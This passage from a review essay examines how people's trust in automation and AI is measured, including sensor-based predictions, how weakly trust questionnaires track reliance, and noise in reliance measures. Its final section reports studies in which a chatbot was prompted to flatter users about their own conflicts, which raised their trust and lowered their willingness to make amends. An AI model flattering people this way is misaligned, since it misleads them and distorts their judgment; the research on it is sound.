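Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the ratings from their mean)

A model that always predicts the mean scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The average score over ten random choices of test trials was 0.64, with a typical error of 0.13 on the slider. This score reflects more than bodily signals, because the candidate predictors also included how often the person agreed with the system, their answers to personality and background questionnaires, and a question after each trial about how much they had relied on the system's recommendation. The reliance question is itself close to a question about trust.

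Differences between people may also account for much of the Q² of 0.64. Some participants gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones. With only 12 people, a few background answers are enough to identify each person, so a regression can predict their usual rating without using their heart or brain signals. An error of 0.13 and a Q² of 0.64 imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.21. If people's averages for each day had a standard deviation of 0.17, a model that predicted only those averages would have a Q² of (0.17 / 0.21)² ≈ 0.66. But Rindfuss and colleagues show that their predictions generally rose and fell with the ratings within a trial, so the signals probably contribute something. Comparing the model with one that always predicts the person's average rating from their other trials that day would show how much.

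Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, trained a separate model for each of ten participants to avoid having to model differences between people. The task was similar, with a trust slider every 30 seconds, but the only sensor data came from 62 EEG electrodes. Their model assumes that trust depends on trust a moment before, and that the relationship between trust and EEG may be nonlinear. Its predictions correlated better with people's ratings than those of a linear model with the same kind of memory (p = .0021) or a linear model with no memory (p < .0001). Its errors were clearly smaller only when compared with those of the model without memory.

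The predictions used "smoothed" estimates, which draw on EEG recorded both before and after the moment in question, so they don't show how well the model would do in real time. How much the ratings varied also differed greatly between people. In one example trial they ranged across 0.76 of the scale, and in another they stayed within 0.15. For someone like the second person, always guessing the same number gives a small error, because there is almost no variation for an EEG model to explain.

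Neither study shows that a model works on new people. Rindfuss and colleagues tested theirs on new trials from the same 12 participants and left testing on unseen participants to future work, while Qin and colleagues trained and tested within each person. Anyone using such a model on a new operator would first have to collect slider ratings from that operator, which would bring back the interruptions the sensors were supposed to avoid.

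The slider also limits the model's validity. Rindfuss and colleagues treat it as the ground truth, partly because it correlates strongly with the 12-statement Jian scale in this task. A model trained on the slider learns to predict what people will say about their trust. Suppose the slider correlates at 0.8 with actual trust and the model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the slider. If the model picks up nothing about trust that the slider misses, its predictions correlate with actual trust at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If people overstate their trust to please the experimenter, the model learns to overstate it too. Calling the model objective because its inputs are voltages is misleading, since it was trained to match self-reports.

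### Measurement without interruption

The main advantage of these signals is that sensors record them continuously, so they can show when something changed, although the researcher may have to ask what it was. A questionnaire at the end of a shift can't show that a doctor's opinion of a classifier dropped at 2:15 and recovered by 4:00.

Physiological and neural signals can be recorded continuously, but they don't always provide a continuous measure of trust. An EEG headset may take 500 readings a second, but an event-related potential has to be averaged over many errors, and the person's trust may change several times before a good system makes 16 of them. Heart-rate variability has to be calculated over a series of heartbeats. Gaze is least affected by this problem because a single look has a clear time and target.

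Kohn and colleagues' recommendations follow roughly the same order. They highly recommend eye tracking alongside questionnaires and behavioral measures, and would keep brain recordings mainly for research on how trust works. A study of the X-ray classifier could ask the doctor for a trust rating every half hour and use eye tracking to follow her checking between ratings. The gaze record would also be useful without any inference about her trust. If she accepts a classification of "no pneumonia" without looking at the lower left lung, the hospital knows that nobody checked that part of the image.

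## How closely questionnaire scores track behavior

Many studies of automation infer trust from behavior. Researchers could record behavior alone, without a questionnaire, if trust scores and reliance rose and fell together. Patton (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, objects that researchers often treat the two as if their correlation were 1. Its first chapter collects correlations from experiments that recorded both how much people said they trusted an automated system and whether they used it or agreed with it.

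These correlations averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow normal distributions, then of two randomly chosen people, the one who trusts the system more also relies on it more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In a later journal review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also report a low average correlation between trust ratings and reliance across people. They found that when experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

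### What goes into the average

The extremes of Patton's range come from small samples. The highest correlation, 0.71, is from an experiment with 6 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. The lowest, −0.23, is from an experiment with 18 people, and its interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.27. Both intervals include 0.15, so the wide range is poor evidence that trust matters a great deal in some settings and not at all in others.

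Some people also count more than once. Five of the 25 correlations are from one publication, Chien and colleagues (2020). Two of them are based on 360 people each and three on 120 each, and since three times 120 is 360, these may well be the same people. Patton calls the 0.15 a weighted average, but giving every correlation equal weight produces the same figure. Other ways of combining the 25 correlations give different results:

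| Method | Average r |
|---|---|
| Every correlation counts equally | 0.15 |
| Correlations count in proportion to their number of participants | 0.16 |
| The same, without Chien and colleagues | 0.10 |
| One average per publication, all publications equal | 0.23 |

The overall average also combines different behaviors. The average correlation is 0.13 for compliance with alarms or advice, 0.21 for what is labeled "reliance" (in Patton's terms, relying on silence) and 0.07 for switching the automation on. In one publication, trust had slightly negative correlations with all three measures of compliance and slightly positive correlations with all three measures of relying on silence. The average of all six is about 0.02, which obscures the difference between the two behaviors.

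The average may be too high because some results are missing. One paper gave a figure for its significant correlation with reliance but not for its nonsignificant correlation with compliance, and Patton had to leave out many other papers that reported too few statistics. The newest experiment in the collection dates from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Still, every method in the table gives a low figure, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other, though this evidence does not establish that 0.15 applies to every AI system.

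Patton reports two average correlations between trust and monitoring, −0.14 across four correlations and −0.31 with one of them left out. The three negative correlations are −0.25 and −0.27, both from Hergeth and colleagues' 35 drivers, and −0.41 from a study of 6 people. The fourth, 0.35, comes from a study of 45 people, who had to click to see more information before they accepted or rejected the automation's suggestion. Patton leaves it out of the second average because he considers clicking a different behavior from glancing at a display. Based on the second average, Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust, but that average covers at most 41 people and excludes the largest sample.

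### Three kinds of agreement

Patton's correlations measure between-person agreement, which is whether people who trust a system more also rely on it more. Within-person agreement means that one person relies on a system more at times when she trusts it more, and treatment-level agreement means that a change to the system changes both trust and reliance. A study can find one kind of agreement without the others.

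Suppose the hospital updates its X-ray classifier twice. After using each version, the night doctor and the day consultant rate their trust in it from 1 to 7, and the hospital records how often each of them switches to the classifier's answer after initially disagreeing with it.

| Version | Night doctor's trust | Night doctor's switch rate | Consultant's trust | Consultant's switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
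| Original | 2 | 70% | 5 | 0% |
| First update | 3 | 80% | 6 | 10% |
| Second update | 4 | 90% | 7 | 20% |

Each doctor switches more often as their trust grows, so within-person agreement is perfect. Treatment-level agreement is also perfect, because each update raises both average trust and the average switch rate. But the consultant always trusts the classifier more than the night doctor does and relies on it less. Someone who pooled all six pairs of numbers would get a correlation of −0.75 and might conclude that trust reduces reliance.

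A regression can separate the effects if researchers measure each person several times:

reliance now = a + B × (person's average trust) + W × (trust now − person's average trust)

W describes changes within a person, and in the example it is 10 percentage points for each point of trust. B describes differences between people. It is about −23 percentage points for each point of trust, because the consultant's average trust is 3 points higher and his average switch rate is 70 percentage points lower.

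### Differences between people

Recent studies of AI advice have found somewhat higher correlations than Patton's average, such as 0.25 in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues and 0.35 for the health advice scale by Kopka and colleagues. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a correlation of 0.45 between trust in an automated aid and compliance with its advice. Even at that correlation, trust scores account for only about 20% of the variation in compliance.

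*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study for the US Army, found no relationship between questionnaire scores and behavior. Seventeen military aviators each completed four five-minute trials in a simulator, handling four tasks at once, such as tracking a target and answering radio calls. They could hand any task to the automation on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped. They filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation before the trials and the 12-statement Jian scale after each one.

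Scores on the two questionnaires were related (p = .047), but neither predicted how long aviators left the automation on, how often they chose to use it, or whether they followed the prompts. Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behavior. However, a study of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between individuals only if the correlation is about 0.63 or stronger. Having the same chance of detecting Patton's 0.15 would take about 350 people. The study is therefore evidence against a strong relationship, but it can't distinguish a weak one from none. The analysis also mixes differences between aviators with changes in each aviator's trust, because aviators rated their trust after every trial.

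### Changes within a person

There is much less evidence on whether a person's reliance follows her own trust. The highest correlations that might seem to answer this come from *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017). Its 21 participants played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. For each glass, a warning light indicated whether it was faulty, the participant chose to pass or examine it, and the screen showed its true condition. The participant then rated their trust in the warning system from 1 to 7. Participants judged 30 glasses with each of four systems, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

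The team calculated reliance over ten glasses at a time:

reliance score = |times followed − times opposed| / 10

Someone who always does the opposite of what the light indicates gets the maximum score of 1, because her choices depend entirely on the light. Yu and colleagues averaged trust and reliance across all participants, moved the ten-glass window forward one glass at a time, and correlated the two curves. The correlation was 0.98 for the 70% system, 0.67 for the 80% system and 0.06 for the 90% system. From about the nineteenth glass onward, when trust had settled, the correlations were 0.76, 0.86 and 0.92, respectively. They conclude that a system could infer its users' trust from their behavior without asking them.

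These correlations compare the group's average trust with its average reliance at each point in time, so they do not describe any individual. Neighboring windows also share nine of their ten glasses, and 30 glasses provide only three windows with no overlap. This overlap smooths both curves, and two smoothed curves that both drift downward will correlate almost perfectly even if they are unrelated. The study therefore gives some evidence that average trust and average reliance can follow similar paths, but not that anyone could infer one user's trust from her choices.

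One of Patton's own experiments comes closer to the within-person question. When people had to detect hostile ships, their use of the automation depended partly on changes in the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves. This supports a connection over time between use and trust relative to self-confidence, rather than trust alone.

People can also turn more often to an adviser they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students considered teaching assistants credible but avoided asking them for help, and they often used AI even though they doubted its competence. One student thought AI was terrible at math but said it was the only option at 2 a.m.

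Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. They interviewed too few students to establish that, and the students described their habits instead of being observed. People who say they use AI "more than I probably should", as one student did, may also be wrong about how much they use it. The interviews do give a realistic example of low trust with high reliance, a pattern that averages across people can hide. But a student may still use AI less after it makes an embarrassing mistake, even if she consults it more often than she consults her teachers.

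### Changes to a system's reliability

Researchers can most easily test treatment-level agreement by changing how often a system is right. Patton's chapter found that trust and reliance usually both rose when a system became more reliable, but the studies did not report enough figures to calculate by how much. Patton and Wickens's later comparison provides those rates. For example, if a more accurate system raised average trust by 6 points out of 100 and reliance rose half as fast, reliance would increase by 3 percentage points. The exact ratio depends on how researchers put ratings and behavior on a common scale, so it is less certain than the finding that both rose.

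*Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016) reports a case where reliance barely changed, in what appears to be the same drinking-glass experiment. By the end, trust ratings ranked the four systems in order of accuracy, but reliance was between 95% and 98% for the three best systems and clearly lower only for the 70% system. This was sensible, because participants couldn't see the glass before they decided and had only the light to go on. Following the light is better than guessing as long as it is right more often than wrong, so a perfectly rational participant could trust the 70% system much less than the 90% system and still follow both every time.

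*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found the reverse, that reliance changed but trust did not. In the study, 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, saw an automated aid's answer, and then answered again. Across 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Every ten images, participants used a slider to rate how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

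The switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 images when the aid improved, and fell by about 3 points per block when it got worse. The difference between the two trends was clear (p < .001), though neither trend was clear by itself. Trust ratings showed no detectable change in either group. Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. The behavioral effect was small. Judging by the trends, switching changed by only about 10 to 15 points, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50.

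The kind of error an aid makes matters as well as the number. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision warning aid that tended either to miss dangers or to give false alarms. The team made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either aid, but people complied more with alarms from the aid that tended to miss dangers and relied more on silence from the aid that tended to give false alarms.

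Both responses fit Meyer's distinction between compliance and relying on silence, but a trust score alone would have made the aids appear to affect people in the same way. An overall agreement rate could also miss the difference. If people complied with 80% of one aid's alarms and relied on 60% of its silences, and the figures were reversed for the other aid, the average would be 70% for both.

### Changes to advice and explanations

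Designers often want to know whether a different label or explanation will affect trust and reliance. In five experiments reported in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, You, Yang and Li found that people trusted algorithmic advisers more than human ones and followed their advice more closely, although the advice was identical. Trust and reliance therefore agreed at the treatment level, but this doesn't establish that the participants who trusted the algorithm most also followed it most.

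Other studies have found changes in only one of the measures. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues argue that confusing trust with reliance may explain why studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust. They describe one study in which explanations increased "trust" and another in which an interface that revealed how an algorithm worked did not change it. These results could both be correct, because the first study measured how many of the AI's predictions people followed, as a share of the total, and the second used a survey score.

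*Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) measured both trust scores and reliance in 380 people who revised prices after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw which facts had most influenced the recommendation, a second also saw what changes would have led to a different recommendation, and a control group saw no explanation. Explanations increased the weight of advice in some decisions but did not detectably change scores on the Jian trust scale. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would often miss a difference in trust smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations. Whether people had to raise or lower a price affected their reliance more than the explanations did.

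In an experiment with 156 people, Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021) found that participants trusted incorrect advice less than correct advice but still changed their answers toward it. *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox* describes this as a "paradoxical gap" between what people say and what they do, but the findings are compatible. Someone might give correct advice a weight of 0.6 and incorrect advice a weight of 0.3, so that she relies less on the advice she trusts less while still moving toward it. It would be paradoxical if people gave both kinds of advice equal weight despite trusting the incorrect advice less. Telling participants how accurate the system was raised both trust and reliance when the advice was incorrect and lowered both when it was correct, so the two measures changed in the same direction.

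People can also report more trust in one design than another yet do worse with it on the task it was meant to support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. The 65 people who saw explanations answered 24 questions, half with "deductive" explanations, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and half with "inductive" ones, which showed four meals the AI had identified as similar.

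Buçinca and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more when it gave deductive explanations rather than inductive ones (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale, p = .01), and 65% said they trusted the deductive version more. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with deductive explanations and 63% with inductive ones (p = .01). Each person saw only about three errors with each kind, but the main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment.

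They conclude that trust ratings do not predict performance and should complement performance measures rather than replace them. The ratings do agree with another measure of behavior, however. With only two possible answers, shared errors count as agreement, so the agreement rates were:

Deductive: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.52 ≈ 74%

Inductive: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.37 ≈ 68%

When shown deductive explanations, people reported trusting the AI more and agreed with it more often, but much of the extra agreement was with its mistakes. Trust ratings therefore rose along with reliance, while appropriate reliance fell.

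The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw similar explanations and predicted the AI's decisions instead of making their own. They trusted the AI more with inductive explanations (3.55 against 3.40, p = .02). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's decisions forced people to study the explanations, so they favored the kind that took less effort. A team that tested its explanations this way would have chosen the inductive design. People making real decisions trusted that design less, but it helped them catch more errors.

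## Why questionnaire scores and behavior come apart

Patton's pooled correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance could mean that trust has little influence on what people do, or that researchers measured trust or reliance badly. Longer tests and better questionnaires would raise the correlation if poor measurement is lowering it, but not if reliance depends mainly on things other than trust.

### Trust relative to self-confidence

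Someone deciding whether to use automation usually has to compare it with doing the task herself. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) studied this comparison in a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers, which operators could use or replace with manual control. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own control. A statistical model based on these ratings over time accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in controller use. Lee and Moray published this work as a journal article in 1994.

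These percentages are compatible with a correlation of 0.15 because the model included self-confidence as well as trust, and gave each operator a separate bias for or against automation. These biases account for stable differences between people, which a correlation between people depends on. In a further experiment, Lee found that the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

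Gao and Lee later built a model in which preference for automation is simply trust minus self-confidence. As Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, trust in this model moves gradually toward the operator's latest impression of what the automation can do. Leaving out random variation:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × latest impression

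Suppose that s is 0.2, an operator's trust is 7, and her self-confidence stays at 6. After a fault, she estimates the automation's ability at 3. Her trust falls to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, which is still above 6, so she keeps using the automation. After another fault like it, her trust falls to about 5.6, a smaller drop than the first, but she takes over because her trust is now below her self-confidence.

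Self-confidence also weakens the correlation across people. If use depends entirely on trust minus self-confidence, and the two vary equally between people and correlate at ρ, then trust alone correlates with use at:

r = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This gives r = 0.71 if trust and self-confidence are unrelated and r = 0.50 if they correlate at 0.5. For r to be as low as 0.15, they would have to correlate at about 0.96. People's confidence in themselves is unlikely to match their trust in a machine that closely, so self-confidence probably explains only part of the gap between questionnaire scores and behavior.

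### Patton's experiments

Patton tested the comparison in three experiments in which people could turn an aid on or off. In the first, 150 students worked in a simulated warehouse, where they matched barcodes and had three seconds to dispatch each truck once it was full. An alert could tell them when to act, but it was wrong for 2 trucks in 15. After trying the task with and without the alert, the students chose twice whether to have it on.

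Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but trust did not distinguish those who chose it once from those who chose it twice. The difference between trust and self-confidence distinguished all three groups, though only barely between students who chose the alert once and those who chose it twice (p = .05). The students gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

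Students who had first done the task by hand chose the alert more often than those who had started with the alert (p = .04), although the difference between trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that starting by hand made the benefit of the alert easier to notice.

The second experiment gives the theory less support. Fifty people tried to identify one hostile ship among up to 20 others and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. Use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with trust (p = .08) and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence (p = .06). Patton counts the second figure as support, but neither correlation is statistically significant, and subtracting self-confidence barely changed the correlation. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it.

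In the third experiment, 86 people did the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. The aid was on in 45% of trials with 2 ships and 78% with 15. Among people who chose whether to use it at both levels, trust was 3.20 with 2 ships and 3.21 with 15, while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. Going from 2 to 15 ships therefore increased use of the aid while trust barely changed.

| Rating | Correlation with use of the aid | Share of variation in use |
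|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.12 | 1% |
| Self-confidence | −0.28 | 8% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | 0.32 | 10% |

Most of the predictive power came from self-confidence. When Patton included the number of ships in a regression, self-confidence still predicted use, but trust did not detectably predict it. These results may not apply to aids that are always on. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer with such an aid, in which trust predicted reliance and self-confidence did not.

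### Workload, stakes and alternatives

Differences in self-confidence can weaken the correlation between trust scores and reliance, because two people who trust an aid equally may rely on it to different degrees. A workload that is the same for everyone mainly changes average reliance. It weakens the correlation only if people respond to it differently or if it pushes nearly everyone toward the same behavior. With 28 ships, people used the aid 83% of the time, which left little variation in reliance for trust to predict.

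A lack of alternatives can also weaken the relationship between trust and reliance. If a hospital requires doctors to accept an X-ray classifier's answer at night, whether they accept it will be unrelated to how much they trust it. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't tell how much the automation is helping. They add that time limits and the effort of engaging a system can change reliance without changing trust.

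Higher stakes can reduce reliance for a similar reason. A doctor who believes that the classifier is right 95% of the time may accept its answer for a routine check-up but read the image herself before an operation. She trusts the classifier just as much in both cases, but an error before an operation would do more harm. If all participants face the same stakes and have enough freedom to act differently, trust should predict reliance better than in a study that mixes routine and dangerous cases.

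### General attitudes and single decisions

A trust questionnaire usually measures a person's attitude toward a system, while each decision to rely on it concerns one case. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) defined attitudes and behavior by their target, action, context and time. They reviewed earlier research and found strong relationships between attitudes and behavior only when at least the target and the action matched. Neither matches when the statement "I can trust the system", which is about the whole system and names no action, is compared with the act of accepting its classification of one blurred X-ray.

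The principle fits the health advice study by Kopka and colleagues, in which trust in the specific advice predicted switching best and general propensity to trust technology predicted it worst.

Attitude research also suggests that a general attitude predicts a sum of many acts better than any one of them, because the peculiarities of single cases tend to cancel out. If an attitude correlates at r with each act, and the acts correlate at c with each other, its correlation with the sum of k acts is:

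R = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

With r = 0.15 and c = 0.2, a sum of 20 acts gives R = 0.31. Adding more acts cannot raise R above 0.15 / √0.2 = 0.34.

An agreement rate combines many decisions, but it measures only how often someone accepts a system's answers. Someone who distrusts a hospital's AI system may accept its answers as often as her colleagues do, yet check them more carefully and advise the hospital not to renew the contract. Her trust score would predict a combined measure of all three behaviors better than it predicts her agreement rate. Researchers could also improve the match by changing the questionnaire to ask how much people trust each piece of advice before they decide whether to accept it.

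The two measures can also cover different periods. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that scores on a laboratory task were largely independent of questionnaire answers about impulsivity and apathy. One possible explanation in the paper is that a task captures behavior at one moment, while even a questionnaire about the past four weeks covers a much longer period. Such a mismatch does not make the behavioral measure better. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of French schools, questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioral task did.

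### Noise in short tasks

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much random error weakens a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trust scores × reliability of behavior)

If trust scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioral measure has a reliability of 0.5, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is about 0.67. Dividing by this number, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of 0.22, and an observed correlation of 0.25 implies a true correlation of 0.37. Trust would then account for 5% or 14% of the variation in reliance, instead of 2% or 6%.

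Reliability in this formula means how consistently a measure ranks people. Apart from changes that affect everyone equally, it is:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

A precise task can be unreliable if people hardly differ on it. With an error variance of 4, reliability is 0.8 if the variance between people is 16, but 0.2 if that variance is 1.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known psychological tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people name the color in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word names a different color. Every laboratory in a large replication project found this delay, but its size had a reliability of only 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another, despite 720 trials per session. In the flanker task, the delay had reliabilities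 of 0.40 and 0.57. The parts of an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone in much the same way, because this similarity makes an average effect easy to detect, but it also makes individuals hard to rank. The same could be true of a reliance task that reliably shows people following a more accurate AI more often, although Hedge and colleagues did not include one among their seven tasks.

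Reliance tasks are often far shorter as well. In the student support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, each person judged only 15 cases. Chance alone would give the agreement rates a standard deviation of 0.114, and the observed value was 0.125, which implies a reliability of 1 − (0.114 / 0.125)² ≈ 0.17. If the trust scores had a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.64.

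That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats all 15 cases as alike, but it shows how much a short task might fail to detect. A measure with a reliability of 0.17 after 15 cases would need about 300 cases to reach 0.8, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test. Redesigning the task may be more practical. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes modified versions of standard tasks that measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

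The difference between two scores is often less reliable than either score alone. For one group in the flanker task, response times had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66 in the two conditions, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Measures of how well people distinguish good advice from bad, such as d′, also subtract one rate from another, so they may rank people even less reliably than agreement rates do.

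Trust minus self-confidence is also a difference score, so subtracting could add noise. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. Their answers correlated with use at 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the difference score, so noise from subtracting was not the main reason the ratings predicted use so weakly.

### Answers that share a method

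Trust scores predicted people's intentions very well in the vignette studies by McGrath and colleagues, perhaps partly because both measures were questionnaires. Some people favor high numbers, and others try to answer consistently, so two sets of answers can correlate more strongly than the attitudes behind them.

Suppose that trust and intention correlate at 0.5, and that 30% of the variation in the answers about each comes from the same answering habits. The observed correlation is then:

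0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65

Suppose trust also correlates at 0.5 with behavior, and answering habits do not affect behavior. The observed correlation between trust scores and behavior is then √0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42. Shared answering habits therefore inflate the correlation of trust scores with intentions and lower their correlation with behavior.

Self-reports tend to agree with each other. In Patton's third experiment, ratings of self-confidence correlated at 0.89 with ratings of self-efficacy (the belief that one can do a given task), yet neither had a correlation with use stronger than 0.28, positive or negative. This is weak evidence of shared answering habits, since the two questions asked nearly the same thing. In Lee and See's account, intentions are closer to trust than behavior is, so they should correlate more strongly with trust even without any bias. To separate these explanations, researchers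 could ask about trust and intention on different days and in different formats. If the correlation fell sharply, shared answering habits would be a likely cause of the original correlation.

### Whether a questionnaire changes later behavior

Answering questions about trust might change how people later treat the AI, which psychologists call a question-behavior effect. For example, someone who has just rated a system poorly may start to check it more carefully. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (*Questioning trust in AI research*, 2025) looked for this effect among 149 people who classified patterns in images with an AI's help. Participants filled in a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of trials. Those who answered before the second block had completed the first without any trust questions, so they served as a comparison group.

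Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire had a detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. With about 75 people in each half of the sample, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.46 standard deviations, so a modest effect remains possible.

Even if answering a trust questionnaire does affect later behavior, that would not necessarily explain low correlations between the two. If people try to act consistently with their answers, trust scores should predict behavior better. Schrills and colleagues nevertheless found "notably low" correlations between trust and reliance. Participants' reliance instead matched the reliability that the instructions had stated for the AI. If most people agree with the AI about as often as the instructions suggest, there is little variation in reliance for differences in trust to explain.

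Depending on a system may also influence how much people trust it, and this is harder to rule out. Patton cites an early proposal by Sheridan that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. In the warehouse experiment, Patton asked about trust after the choices so that the questions would not influence them, but the result from Schrills and colleagues suggests that asking first is less risky.

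### One construct or two

Noise, mismatched scope and shared answering habits could all exist even if trust and reliance were a single construct. In that case, reliance would be trust expressed in action, and a perfect questionnaire would predict perfectly recorded behavior. Answering a questionnaire could also change people's behavior (a question-behavior effect) whether trust and reliance are one construct or two.

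If questionnaires and behavioral measures captured the same construct, random noise would have to be extreme to make them look like measures of two different ones. For a true correlation of 1 to appear as 0.15, with trust scores at a reliability of 0.9, the behavioral measure would need a reliability of 0.15² / 0.9 = 0.025, which means almost all the differences in people's measured behavior would be due to chance. Even the agreement rates from 15 cases had a higher estimated reliability, at 0.17.

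In Patton's third experiment, one question about self-confidence predicted use better than a trust scale with high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.87). Noise also can't easily explain this result, because any noise in the record of use affected both correlations.

The effect of workload is the strongest evidence that trust and reliance are separate constructs. Going from 2 ships to 15 raised use of the aid by 33 percentage points but did not change average trust. Random error is an unlikely explanation because it tends to cancel out in averages. A difference in scope between the ratings and the behavior is not a good explanation either, because people rated their trust separately after the 2-ship and 15-ship blocks. A single construct is still possible if trust is defined to include self-confidence, workload and whatever else leads people to use a system, but trust would then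 predict reliance by definition, and the prediction could not be tested.

Two constructs can be closely related even when their measures correlate weakly. An observed correlation of 0.25 could reflect a true correlation of 0.37 or 0.64, depending on how noisy the behavioral measures are. Researchers could narrow that range by recording a few hundred decisions per person and repeating the measurement on another day.

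## What human-subject alignment studies have measured

Trust and reliance can change separately, so an experiment's conclusion depends on which one the researchers measured. Alignment researchers have often used trust questionnaires to study chatbots that flatter people. When they study people who have to judge an AI's output, they usually score whether those people reach the right answer.

### Flattery and people's view of their own conduct

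Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants then rated the chatbot and themselves on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

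| Outcome | What it is | Sycophantic minus disapproving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Attitude to the chatbot | +0.45 |
| Performance trust | Attitude to the chatbot | +0.43 |
| Quality of the responses | Attitude to the chatbot | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Intention | +0.61 |
| Having been in the right | Judgment of oneself, showing influence | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Intention, showing influence | −0.49 |

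Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot, so the differences in the last two outcomes show the chatbots' influence. None of the six outcomes measures reliance, because the team did not observe whether anyone apologized or used the chatbot again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and the intention to return to the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, the *Science* version) includes one measure closer to behavior. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit, read an AI's opinion and wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody sent the messages.

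Reddit users had judged the person in these imagined conflicts to be in the wrong. If we accept their verdict, participants who were persuaded otherwise relied too much on the chatbot. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the result shows that the chatbot influenced people but not that they relied on it too much. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot and no group without AI, so they can't rule out that the disapproving chatbot made people doubt themselves as much as the sycophantic one reassured them.

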